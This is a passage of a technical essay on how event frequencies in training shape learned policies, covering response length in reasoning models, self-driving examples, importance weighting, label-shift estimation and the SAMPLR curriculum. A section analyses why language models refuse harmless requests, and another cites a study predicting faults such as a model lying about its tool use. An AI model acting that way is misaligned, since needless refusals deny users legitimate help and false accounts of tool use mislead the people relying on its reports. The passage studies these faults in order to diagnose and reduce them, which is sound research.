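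When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with PPO on four Olympiad problems that it never solved, its responses grew longer. When it trained on sets of four competition problems that it sometimes solved, its responses got shorter as its accuracy rose, even for the hardest set, which it initially solved 16% of the time. This result counts against the version of the frequency explanation in which hard problems lengthen responses because their solutions are long. Repeated failure seems to affect response length more than difficulty does.

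The effect also appeared on other questions. After the model trained on eight mathematics problems, its average response length on four test sets fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. These figures are somewhat better than typical, because Fatemi and colleagues chose saved versions of the model that combined short responses with reasonable accuracy. Accuracy fell on three of the four sets, but a large gain on the fourth, which contained science questions, raised the average.

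With GRPO, the model's responses to four problems it never solved shrank instead, to fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, so only a penalty for departing from the starting model still influenced training, and Fatemi and colleagues think short responses incurred less of it. Whether such problems lengthen or shorten responses can therefore depend on the algorithm.

They also dispute part of the argument about GRPO's loss. A longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum, so the division alone doesn't determine which length GRPO favours. They argue that when a response is wrong, GRPO makes the token that ended it less likely at that point, so the model tends to continue. They agree on the direction of the effect, but their explanation doesn't seem to need the division by length, which may be why responses still grew under Dr. GRPO.

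Wu and colleagues tried another weighting, a loss that gives every token in a batch the same weight, so that long responses count for more in total. With the same training questions, responses to AIME-24 problems then averaged 6,334 tokens instead of 5,151. According to *VL Norm* (2025), a similar scheme in the DAPO algorithm also introduces a bias that depends on length.

These experiments give good evidence that both the loss and the choice of problems can change the length of responses. They give weaker evidence that a shortage of easy problems makes answers to easy questions longer. A direct test would be to train four copies of a model under the same token limit, one for each combination of with or without easy problems and with or without the division by length. Researchers could then compare the length of the copies' answers to questions that the starting model always solved.

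Developers can get a first indication of this failure from their training records by tracking the lengths of right and wrong responses separately. If only the wrong ones grow longer, changing the loss is the easier thing to try first. If right answers to questions the model always solves also grow longer, training a copy with more easy problems is worth trying.

### Refusing harmless requests

Frequency could matter more for refusals, because the user's intention is often a hidden factor. Most people who ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident, but a few want to hurt someone, and both may use the same words. When they do, the model has to treat them alike, as the car does with vans that look the same.

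An example with invented numbers shows how the training mixture could change the best policy. Suppose refusing a harmless user has a loss of 1 and helping a harmful user has a loss of 100. The model should then refuse if the probability of harmful intent is above 1/101, or about 1%. If half the people who ask this question in training mean harm, refusing is the best policy there. If in deployment only one in 10,000 means harm, the expected loss is 0.01 from answering and almost 1 from refusing, so the model should answer.

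A model's refusal to say how to kill a frozen computer program would need a different explanation. The request is clearly harmless, so the share of harmful users shouldn't affect the best response to it. The model may have seen "kill" mostly in harmful requests and learned to treat the word as a sign of harm. Training on more harmless requests that contain the word could correct this, even if the overall share of harmful requests stayed the same.

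To test whether actual models refuse for these reasons, developers could train copies of one model with harmful requests making up, say, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the training requests, keeping the total number of requests and the scoring rules the same. They would measure how often each copy refuses ambiguous requests, visibly harmless requests that contain alarming words, and clearly harmful requests. If hidden intent is the cause, refusals of ambiguous requests should rise with the share of harmful requests in training. If the alarming words are the cause, adding harmless requests that contain them to the training set should reduce refusals of visibly harmless requests.

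The scoring rules could produce the same refusals. A score that penalises harmful answers severely and unnecessary refusals only slightly favours caution at almost any frequency of harmful requests. If a model still refuses ambiguous requests after its developers have matched the share of harmful ones in training to real use, they should check the scoring next. The refusals may also be deliberate, if the developers care more about the worst case than the average.

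## Setting the frequencies to train on

A developer who finds that the sampler drew icy roads or harmful requests too often still needs a better frequency to train on. Choosing one involves estimating how often the event occurs in real use, deciding whether average performance is the right goal, and planning for rates that vary between places and seasons.

### Estimating deployment frequencies

Logs of real use are the best starting point, if there are any. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using logs to predict the faults of an unreleased language model. The researchers took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last response from each, and had the new model write another. They counted how often the new responses contained undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use. Because the requests came from real users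 and the responses from the new model, they didn't have to assume that the new model would behave like the old one. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as large.

The researchers also measured how much of the error came from the mixture of requests and how much from the replay. When they replayed a released model's own conversations with that same model, the mixture was correct and any remaining error had to come from the replay. This error made up much of the total, especially in the worst estimates, so recent requests were a fairly good guide to later ones. However, a new product feature could change what people ask for, and the logs left out users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For the replay, the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating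 Deployment*, names realistic simulation of tools as a central difficulty.

Developers without their own logs can sometimes use older public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, their estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of fault linked to longer tasks with tools than for the rest, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

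If no logs exist, someone has to go out and count. Official records can be a poor substitute because they miss unreported events. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States, but 382 once unreported ones are included. A developer who used the reported figure to set how often the car comes upon a crash in training would show crashes about half as often as they happen. The place and time of the count also matter. A team that films streets only outside schools at closing time will overestimate how often children appear, so it should weight each place and hour by how much the car will drive there at that time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) similarly recommends making sure that a medical sample covers the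 main groups of patients.

Experts can fill some of the gaps if they also state how sure they are. One way to use an expert's opinion is to treat it as imaginary observations. Suppose a road engineer thinks that 2% of road sections are icy, and considers this opinion worth 100 observations. The opinion then counts as 2 icy sections out of 100. If a survey finds 2 icy sections out of 400, the combined estimate is 4 out of 500, or 0.8%. If the engineer had considered the opinion worth 10,000 observations, the combined estimate would have been 1.9%.

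### Recovering frequencies from an imperfect classifier

A developer may have plenty of recordings but too few people to label them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to use a classifier that makes mistakes to estimate how common each class is. They imagine a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. For months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in January it flags 5%.

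The true share need not be 5%, because the classifier misses some sick patients and flags some healthy ones. Let $h$ be the share of sick patients that it flags, $f$ the share of healthy patients that it flags, and $s$ the share of all patients that it flags. If $p$ is the current share of sick patients, then

$$s=hp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{s-f}{h-f}.$$

Suppose tests on labelled X-rays showed that $h$ is 80% and $f$ is 0.02%. These rates fit the months in which the classifier flagged 0.1% of patients. When it flags 5%, the formula gives a true share of 6.2%. With more than two classes, the developer writes one such equation for each class and solves them together.

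The method works with a biased or inaccurate classifier. But X-rays of sick patients must look the same in January as they did before, the training data must include every class, and the classifier must respond differently enough to each class for the equations to have a single solution.

When an event is rare, a small error in the measured false alarm rate can ruin the estimate. If an event occurs once in 100,000 cases and the classifier raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others, false alarms outnumber real events by about 100 to 1. A developer who measured the false alarm rate as 0.101% instead of 0.1% would conclude that the event never happens. Lipton and colleagues note that estimates for rare classes can even come out negative, and they replace those with zero.

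When nobody knows the future frequencies, equal numbers of each class in the training data are a good choice for a classifier used to count events, because the estimation error grows with the ratio of new to old frequencies. The policy can still train on a different mixture.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) developed a newer estimator in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. It starts with the class shares among the classifier's most confident predictions. It then goes through the less confident ones, adjusts each using the shares counted so far, and adds it to the count. On two standard collections of small images, it consistently beat the repeated-correction method of Saerens and colleagues, described earlier. Both collections have ten fairly common classes, so this is weak evidence about events that occur once in 100,000 cases.

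### Events too rare to count

A developer who has checked thousands of streets without finding a particular hazard still doesn't know that its rate is zero. If the rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without the event is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

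A developer needs about 300,000 trials in which an event never occurs to show that it occurs less than once in 100,000 trials. Estimating the rate takes far more. By the formula Kalra and Paddock use, a developer needs to see about 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%. If the event occurs once in 100,000 trials, that takes about 9.6 million trials.

"Driving to Safety" (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much test driving it would take to measure how often self-driving cars kill people. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The same fleet would need about 400 years to estimate a death rate this low to within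 20%.

These figures are optimistic because they assume independent trials and perfect detection. A car that passes the same 300 vans on 1,000 mornings hasn't made 300,000 independent observations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report of zero harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the people reviewing street recordings miss half the hidden children, the upper bound doubles to $6/n$.

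*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it drives a mile. It proposes asking instead how much miles without failures add to developers' existing confidence. This can reduce the number of trials needed, but only if that confidence was justified. The post also warns that the usual assumption that conditions stay the same is normally wrong.

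Extrapolation is another way past the limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that a model misbehaves on each test request, even when that probability is tiny, rather than only recording whether it misbehaves. It then extends the pattern among the highest probabilities to larger numbers of requests. The forecast can cover billions of requests, too many to test individually, but it depends on the pattern continuing and on the test requests resembling future ones.

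Developers often don't need to know a rate precisely. In the van example, the best response to a "clear" sensor reading changes only when the share of vans with a child behind them crosses about one in 21. If developers checked about 60 vans and found no child behind any of them, they could conclude that the rate is below that, provided the vans were a fair sample of real streets.

A developer should not treat the upper bound as an estimate. After 3,000 trials without the event, the bound is one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a sampler set to the bound would draw the event 100 times too often.

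### Oversampling as raised stakes

The opening section noted that frequency and reward are partly interchangeable. Rewriting the sum that training maximises gives the exact exchange rate:

$$\sum_i q_i R_i(\pi)=\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}R_i(\pi)\right).$$

Training at the frequencies $q_i$ is thus equivalent to training at the deployment frequencies $p_i$ with every return in episodes of kind $i$ multiplied by $q_i/p_i$. If a hazard occurs in one episode in 10,000 and the sampler draws it in one in 100, the multiplier is 100. The multiplier for all other episodes is 0.99, so returns in hazard episodes rise by a factor of 101 relative to returns in the others. The multiplier applies to every reward in those episodes, including the reward for making progress as well as the penalty for a crash.

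For example, the banana was the better choice in the fruit experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Multiplying the apple's reward by 10/7 makes the two choices equally good. Multiplying the odds that the apple is correct by 10/7 has the same effect, because it raises the share of cases in which the apple is correct from 70% to the threshold of about 77%.

A developer may deliberately oversample dangerous events to give them more weight, for example because the reward function makes hitting a child only 1,000 times worse than a short delay. But it's usually better to raise the penalty in the reward function, where colleagues can see the number and argue about it. A multiplier hidden in the sampler changes whenever someone adds a batch of scenarios, and it makes it easy to count the same harm twice. The remaining reason to oversample is to give the policy practice with these events, which a larger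 penalty does not provide.

### Average, tail and regret

A developer can also change the goal. Suppose 2% of the road sections a car drives on have invisible ice, and the car has to use the same speed on every section, chosen from three options. The table gives invented returns per section and three ways to judge each speed.

| Speed | Return if dry | Return if icy | Average return | Average of worst 10% | Largest regret |
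|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −400 | 90 | 0 | 440 |
| Medium | 85 | 0 | 83.3 | 68 | 40 |
| Slow | 45 | 40 | 44.9 | 44 | 55 |

Driving fast has the best average here, as it would at any ice frequency below about 3.6%. Above that, medium speed is best until more than half the sections are icy, when slow driving becomes best.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes, here the worst 10%. For every 100 sections driven fast, the ten worst are the two icy ones and eight dry ones, with an average return of 0. Medium speed has a CVaR of 68 and is the best choice. The best speed depends on the share of outcomes included in the average, which the developer has to choose. Fast driving is best if that share is more than about 55%, and slow driving is best if it is less than 4%.

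CVaR is closely related to oversampling. In the worst 10% of outcomes, ice makes up 20% of sections instead of 2%, so a developer who drew ice ten times too often would get the same scores. The match is exact here because ice gives the lowest return at every speed. In a realistic task, the worst outcomes depend on how the policy behaves, so a fixed sampler can't reproduce CVaR exactly.

*Regret* is the shortfall from the best that any policy could have achieved in the same setting. On a dry section, the best return is 100, so slow driving has a regret of 55. On an icy one, the best return is 40, so fast driving has a regret of 440. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

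$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\left[\max_{\pi'}U^\theta(\pi')-U^\theta(\pi)\right].$$

This favours medium speed, which is never more than 40 points short. The calculation doesn't use the 2%. Jiang, who objects to arbitrary assumptions about frequencies, bases his training methods on minimax regret.

Minimax regret is less extreme than maximising the worst return, which would favour slow driving. It also handles hopeless situations better. If a landslide destroys the car at any speed, every policy has the same return there, and so zero regret. Jiang and colleagues point out that curricula which select tasks for high regret therefore avoid those that no policy can solve. A curriculum that selected only for the lowest return would keep returning to the landslide.

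### Whether to train for the worst case

One argument for training for bad cases is that developers know little about frequencies. After 50 sections without ice, the upper bound on the rate of ice is still about 6%. The speed with the best average result changes when that rate passes 3.6%, so the data don't settle which speed is best. Minimax regret at least limits the loss if the developer guesses the rate wrong.

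A developer who is unsure of a rate can average over the possible rates. Suppose the developer thinks that ice rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely. The average return changes linearly with the rate, so the developer can use 3% and choose to drive fast. Compared with medium speed, this gains about 11 points per section if the true rate is 1% and loses about 6 if it is 5%, so it is better on average. But every car in the fleet uses the same policy, so if the rate is 5% they all do worse at once. If a run of crashes would do more harm than the sum of the individual crashes, perhaps by destroying trust in the technology, the developer has to include that extra harm before taking the average.

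Some harms are also irreversible. Minutes saved by other passengers can't make up for a child's death, but an average treats the two as exchangeable. The usual answer is that irreversibility justifies a very large penalty but doesn't make frequency irrelevant. People accept small risks of death whenever they travel, and few would accept a walking-pace speed limit to remove them. Someone who rejects any such trade-off could instead limit the chance of a fatal crash and choose the policy with the best average among those that stay below the limit. Checking whether a policy meets that limit still requires deployment frequencies.

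Excessive caution also harms people. A car that drives too slowly can delay an ambulance, and a passenger who gives up on it may drive home drunk. Kalra and Paddock put road deaths in the United States at roughly 32,000 a year and attribute more than 90% of crashes to human error. If self-driving cars become safer than people, rules that keep them off the road lead to more deaths. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) ask how policymakers should weigh smaller short-term risks against larger long-term gains.

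Someone who favors caution can answer that these gains are uncertain, while a pedestrian hit by an early model is certainly hurt and may never benefit. This is a good objection to releasing a dangerous car, but a weaker argument for one that drives so cautiously that it causes harm, because the people it harms didn't agree to the risk either.

Worst-case training still depends partly on frequencies, because someone has to decide which cases to include. If a developer includes a road with a collapsed bridge just over the top of a hill, where only slow cars can stop in time, minimax regret will favour slow driving everywhere, however rare such roads are. A developer who leaves that road out because it's too unlikely is making a judgement about frequency.

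The average with openly stated penalties is therefore the better default when the data can show which policy scores best on it. If the data can't show this, and one of the candidate policies could do terrible damage, minimax regret or CVaR is a reasonable safeguard. The developer should then report how much the safeguard lowers the average return. In the example, choosing medium speed lowers it by 6.7 points per section.

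### When the rate is unknown or varies

Some frequencies have no single correct value. Suppose that 0.5% of road sections are icy on 90% of days, and 15.5% are icy on the other 10%. The overall rate is still 2%, so a car that has to choose one speed for the whole year should drive fast, for an average return of 90. But on the icier days, driving fast gives an average return of only 22.5, while medium speed would give about 72.

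If the car receives the day's rate as an input, for example from a weather service, it can drive fast on most days and at medium speed on the icier ones, which raises its average return to about 95. To train such a policy, the sampler first draws a rate for the day, then uses it to decide which sections are icy, and passes the rate to the policy. Because the policy can see the rate, though not the ice itself, the earlier condition on hidden factors implies that the best policy doesn't depend on how often the sampler draws each kind of day. The developer can include many icy days for practice without making the car too cautious on ordinary ones, as long as the share of icy sections on each day matches the rate the car receives.

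A policy with a memory could instead work out the rate from the road it has seen. At the start of the day, the car would expect ice on 2% of sections and drive fast. After crossing one icy section, it should expect ice on about 12% of the following ones and slow down. For this to work, the sampler has to keep the rate fixed for the whole day, and the policy's memory has to last that long. If the sampler drew a new rate for every section, past ice would not help predict the road ahead, and the policy would learn to ignore it. How often the sampler draws each kind of day matters again, because the car relies on those frequencies until it has seen enough road to estimate the day's rate.

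A car that learns from experience can crash before it has learned about a hazard. It meets its first icy section at full speed, for a return of −400. A single car also can't learn about very rare hazards this way, because it would have to pass hundreds of thousands of vans to learn much about how often children stand behind them. Developers would have to pool observations from the whole fleet and give every car the result.

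The closest direct comparison of the two approaches comes from classifiers. Saerens and colleagues found that correcting a classifier with estimated class shares worked almost as well as correcting it with the true shares, but their tests were easy, with two classes, both common.

Training a policy on a range of rates isn't enough if it gets little practice at some of them, as the black-ice experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows. The ice rate of a training track could be anything from 0% to 100%, but it exceeded 20% on only about one track in 28, 40% on one in 2,100, and 60% on one in 930,000. The researchers compared cars trained at these frequencies with cars that saw more ice but whose updates still reflected the original frequencies.

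| Ice rate in the test | Return, natural frequencies | Return, extra ice with corrected updates |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn as intended for deployment | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −139 | −111 |

Extra practice on ice improved returns at every higher ice rate and barely reduced them at the intended rates. Part of the decline down the table was unavoidable because the simulated ice removed all grip. It is also unclear from the returns whether the cars estimated the ice rate as they drove or just became better at driving on ice. Giving some cars the true rate would have helped distinguish these explanations, because cars that already estimated it well should gain little.

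A rate supplied from outside can be wrong or out of date. In the example, a car that received an ice rate of 0.5% on a day when the true rate was 15.5% would drive fast and earn 22.5 instead of 72. Lipton and colleagues describe a trade-off in estimating a changing rate from recent data. Going further back gives more observations and a steadier estimate, but the estimate responds more slowly to change. The developer can prepare the policy for such errors by having the sampler supply wrong or missing rates about as often as the real source does, so that the policy learns how much to rely on the rate it receives.

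## Oversampling rare events and correcting for it

Developers who oversample a rare event have to correct the policy's updates, or the policy will act as if the event were common. A self-driving car, for example, would crawl past every van. The oldest correction is the importance weight p/q, the event's true probability divided by its probability in training. It works well if the sampler makes only a few skewed draws per episode. Jiang and colleagues developed SAMPLR for tasks in which a hidden event can happen at every step.

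### What a weight changes

Suppose the car passes one van per episode, and a child is behind one van in 100,000 on real streets but one in ten in training. An episode with a child then has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, and an episode without one has a weight of 0.99999/0.9, or about 1.11. The training algorithm multiplies each episode's contribution to the update by its weight. In 100,000 training episodes, the car meets about 10,000 children, who together change the policy about as much as the one child the car would have met at the deployment frequency.

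The advantage is that 10,000 small contributions give a much steadier average than one large contribution that may or may not occur. Suppose the car passes fast and hits every child, at a cost of $C$ each. At the deployment frequency, an episode costs $C$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The variance of this cost, divided by the square of its mean, is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\approx 100{,}000.$$

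With oversampling, an episode contributes $Cp/q$ with probability $q$. The mean is still $pC$, but the relative variance falls to

$$\frac{1-q}{q}=9.$$

To estimate the average cost of collisions with a standard error of 10%, a developer would need about 10 million episodes at the deployment frequency, but only 900 with oversampling and weights.

A sampler can oversample rare events too much. If it put a child behind 99% of the vans, each van without one would have a weight of about 100, and the estimate of the time lost at ordinary vans would become noisy.

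Weighting oversampled events back down restores the deployment average, so it doesn't help when an event affects that average too little for the policy to learn it. The rare biographies in the language-model experiments by Gu and colleagues are an example. If the developers had sampled the biographies more often and then weighted them down, storing them would still have reduced the average error too little for the model to learn them.

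Weighting a whole episode also shrinks some updates that need no correction. Once the car can see the child, the frequency of hidden children no longer affects what the car should do, and the developer wants the car to get as much practice at emergency braking as possible. It therefore makes sense to weight only the decisions the car makes before it can see the child.

### Learning how often to draw an event

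Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied simulators in which the developer can change only how often a rare event begins. The event, such as a broken cable or a gust of wind, must not depend on what the policy does. It naturally occurs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the sampler raises this to $\hat\varepsilon$. A step with the event has weight $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$, and any other step has weight $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$.

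They put these weights into temporal-difference learning, or TD learning. This method keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward from each state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state $s'$:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[w\,(r+\gamma V(s'))-V(s)\big].$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves.

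The algorithm also sets $\hat\varepsilon$, starting by drawing the event half the time and then adjusting the rate to match the share of a state's value that comes from the event. If breakdowns account for a tenth of the expected cost from some state, the sampler draws a breakdown there about a tenth of the time. Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates still converge to the correct values under the event's natural frequency.

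In one test, the rare event occurred once in 1,000 steps and brought a reward of about 10,000. Plain TD learning took 2,300 steps for every step the new algorithm took, enough for a 90% chance of encountering the event. The new algorithm still estimated the value of the starting state more accurately.

A larger test used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and undelivered traffic incurred a large penalty. Frank and colleagues give the natural chance that at least one of nine links fails on a given day as 0.9%, although nine links with that failure rate would give 0.6%. Their algorithm raised the chance to 15.5%, as if each link failed every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly. Plain TD learning needed longer runs to reach the same value, and its estimates varied much more.

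The choice of estimator can also save simulation time. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) compared TD learning with averaging the results of complete runs. They found that TD learning had an advantage when the quantity being estimated depends on rare events.

Frank and colleagues only estimated how well a fixed policy performs, and they assumed that the developer knows which event matters and has a setting that controls it. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) dropped both restrictions in *OFFER* (off-environment reinforcement learning), which alternates between two updates. One uses importance weights to improve the policy, and the other changes the sampler's settings so that the policy's updates vary less from episode to episode. If a certain wind makes a simulated helicopter crash, episodes with that wind produce unusually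 large updates. The sampler can then learn to draw that wind more often, even though nobody has marked it as dangerous.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the landscape, so the car had to change direction in different places, and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. OFFER learned to draw the rare kind of episode about 80% of the time when the car could detect which kind it was in, and about 90% of the time when it couldn't. The rule of Frank and colleagues would give a similar rate. If both kinds of episode carried the same penalty before the multiplication, the rare 1% would account for about 91% of the average penalty.

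In both versions, OFFER did much better than the same learning algorithm trained at natural frequencies. The version in which the car could tell the episodes apart is good evidence that too little practice can produce a bad policy even when nothing is hidden. The car had separate parameters for each kind of episode, so it didn't need to compromise between them and had enough capacity. At natural frequencies, it learned to handle the ordinary landscape, but its average performance barely improved because the shifted landscape accounted for most of the penalty.

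Ciosek and Whiteson also tested a simulated robot arm that usually had plenty of space but occasionally stood near a wall, with a large penalty for hitting it. OFFER learned to avoid the wall even when it was close, while the algorithm that trained on events at their natural frequencies failed to solve the task. They proved that OFFER converges to a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the sampler never rules out an event. A poorly chosen sampler slows training, but OFFER still converges to such a policy.

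In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used weights to train a policy to handle server failures. In their simulation, a mobile user's computing jobs run on small servers at nearby base stations. The policy decides when to move the user's service to another server and whether to keep a backup elsewhere. Storing a backup carries a continuous penalty, but a server failure without a usable backup carries a much larger one. The natural failure rate was 1% per time step.

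They adapted the weights and the adjustable sampling rate to Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. They proved that the version that stores every estimate in a table converges to the best policy for the natural failure rate. The average update is correct because multiplying the raised failure probability by its weight gives back the natural probability.

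In a test with nine base stations and a failure penalty of 15,000, the learned value of an action was about −15 with the backup on a different server from the main service, about −75 with no backup, and about −81 with the backup on the same server, where one failure would disable both. These estimates are probably not exact, because a 1% chance of losing 15,000 should by itself lower the value by 150, but they do favour the separate backup.

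Siew and colleagues then tested policies at the natural failure rate. The policy trained with oversampling had a lower average cost than a policy trained at natural frequencies that could also use backups. Its cost was higher during normal operation, because of the backups, and much lower when a server failed. In the simpler test, which allowed backups at only one location, the policies trained without oversampling learned little more than random placement. Longer training might have improved them, as it did for plain TD learning in the network task.

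### When weights multiply

If a hidden event can occur at many steps, the weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a road has 50 sections, each icy with probability 0.06 independently of the others, and the sampler raises this to 0.3. Each icy section multiplies the episode's weight by 0.2, and each dry one multiplies it by about 1.34. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average of the squared weight is

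$$\left(\frac{p^2}{q}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-q}\right)^{50}\approx 1.274^{50}\approx 180{,}000.$$

As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of weighted episodes by this figure gives the number of unweighted ones that would be equally informative. A million weighted episodes are then only as informative as five or six drawn at natural frequencies.

In this example, a typical training episode has 15 icy sections and a weight of about one in a million. A typical deployment episode has three icy sections. The sampler draws a road with exactly three about once in 36,000 episodes, and that episode has a weight of about 8,300. A few episodes therefore determine almost the whole update, which makes it noisy. Developers can cap the largest weights to reduce the noise, but the capped weights no longer fully correct the frequencies.

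The TD update that Frank and colleagues used covers only one step, so it needs only that step's weight instead of the product. Avoiding the product is harder when states share parameters, because the estimates then also depend on how often the policy visits each state. Their version for that case includes the product of all past weights, and they warn that it can be very noisy. They drop the product by assuming that ordinary and rare-event states share no features. This assumption fails for invisible ice, because an icy section looks just like a dry one.

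A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by oversampling icy roads rather than icy sections. In the black-ice task, each track has its own ice rate $x$, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 15. Suppose the developer changes the parameters to 1 and 5 but still draws the ice on each section at the track's rate. Each episode then needs only one weight, $3(1-x)^{10}$. Tracks with an ice rate above 40% make up 7.8% of training instead of 0.05%, and the average squared weight is only 1.8. But a track with an ice rate of 40% has a weight of 0.018, so experience on it still has little influence on the policy.

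### Whether large networks respond to weights

Weights can also fail for a reason unrelated to variance. As described earlier, Byrd and Lipton found that weights gradually lost their effect on large classifiers during training. The standard loss, cross-entropy, helps to explain this. It never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering it by becoming more confident. As it does, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes come to dominate the loss. Byrd and Lipton cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues that, for a linear classifier whose classes a straight boundary can separate, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples, so its position depends on where the examples lie and not on their number or weights.

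Byrd and Lipton also tested whether weights could correct a difference between training and test frequencies. On photographs from ten classes, the weights improved accuracy early in training, but the benefit faded as training continued. Some networks took up to 200 passes through the data to settle.

In one type of network, batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of the weights' influence. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A penalty on large network parameters also helps, but Byrd and Lipton object to relying on it because the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with p/q, would then determine how strongly the weights act.

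Later work supports the finding and suggests a remedy. Vo also trained networks on photographs with unequal class sizes and reached the same conclusion as Byrd and Lipton.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the problem to the shape of the loss. With cross-entropy, the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its distance from the boundary grows. Multiplying the loss by 10,000 has the same effect as moving the example about 9 units closer, which hardly matters once the distances are large. The paper proposes losses that shrink more slowly, as a power of the distance. With these, multiplying the loss by 10,000 has the same effect as dividing the distance by a fixed factor, which still matters when the distances are large. The paper shows that weights work better with such losses, even in networks large enough to fit all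 their training data.

All these studies concern classifiers. The problem matters less for a policy that trains on fresh draws of a hidden factor, because it can't memorise the outcomes.

Developers can check whether the weights still work by training a second copy of the policy with a different hazard weight. In the earlier van example, the odds of a child after an alarm are 0.0020, about twice the threshold, so the car should brake. If they divide the weight of episodes with a child by ten, the odds implied by training fall to 0.0002, and the copy should drive on after an alarm. If it still brakes, the weights are probably not having their intended effect.

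### How Prioritized Level Replay chooses situations

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) adds a correction to Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), the curriculum that keeps a buffer of levels on which the policy seems to have the highest regret. A level might be a track with ice on particular sections. The true regret is unknown, so PLR estimates it from the size of the errors in the policy's predictions of its own rewards.

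At the start of each episode, the version of PLR that Jiang and colleagues used randomly chooses whether to try a new level or replay one from the buffer. When it tries a new level, it estimates the regret, and if the estimate is high enough, the level replaces the one in the buffer that PLR was least likely to replay. The policy learns only during replays, which made up half the episodes in the driving experiment.

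The probability of replaying each stored level is a mixture:

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C.$$

$P_S$ gives higher probability to levels with high estimated regret, and $P_C$ gives higher probability to levels that PLR has not scored recently, since the policy may have changed in the meantime. $\rho$ controls their relative weights.

The fruit experiment described earlier shows how this can distort the frequency of a hidden factor. If the agent always eats the banana, it misses a reward of 3 when the apple is correct and misses nothing when the banana is, so PLR replays levels where the apple is correct. Once these levels dominate, the agent does better by eating the apple. When it starts doing so, it misses a reward of 10 whenever the banana is correct, and PLR switches to those levels. The share of levels where the apple was correct swung widely during training.

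### Redrawing what the policy cannot see

SAMPLR lets PLR choose the levels but replaces the outcome of each step. In the black-ice task, it works as follows:

1. PLR picks a stored track, for example one with ice on 40% of its sections.
2. The car drives in the main simulator. Suppose it has crossed 20 sections, of which 8 were icy.
3. A *belief model* works out how much ice to expect ahead, given what the car has met so far and the deployment frequencies. Here the expected share is (1 + 8)/(16 + 20), or 25%.
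4. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first, including the car's position and speed. It redraws the ice on all the sections ahead according to the belief model.
5. The second simulator carries out the car's action and returns a reward and a next state. This is a *fictitious transition*, and the policy learns from it. The drive then continues in the main simulator, on the track with 40% ice.

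At the start line, the belief model predicts 6% ice on every track, regardless of how icy the track is. The car therefore learns to set off as it should on real roads. After the car crosses many icy sections, the model predicts more ice, and the car learns to drive on icy roads. Such tracks are rare at natural frequencies, so the curriculum gives the car practice it would otherwise hardly get.

The policy learns from the difference between the result of the fictitious transition and what the policy had predicted:

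$$\delta_t=r'_t+\gamma V(s'_{t+1})-V(s'_t).$$

The primes mark values from the second simulator. The paper prints the two $V$ terms in the opposite order and without $\gamma$, which is presumably an error. SAMPLR uses the same differences to estimate regret, so the correction also affects which levels PLR replays.

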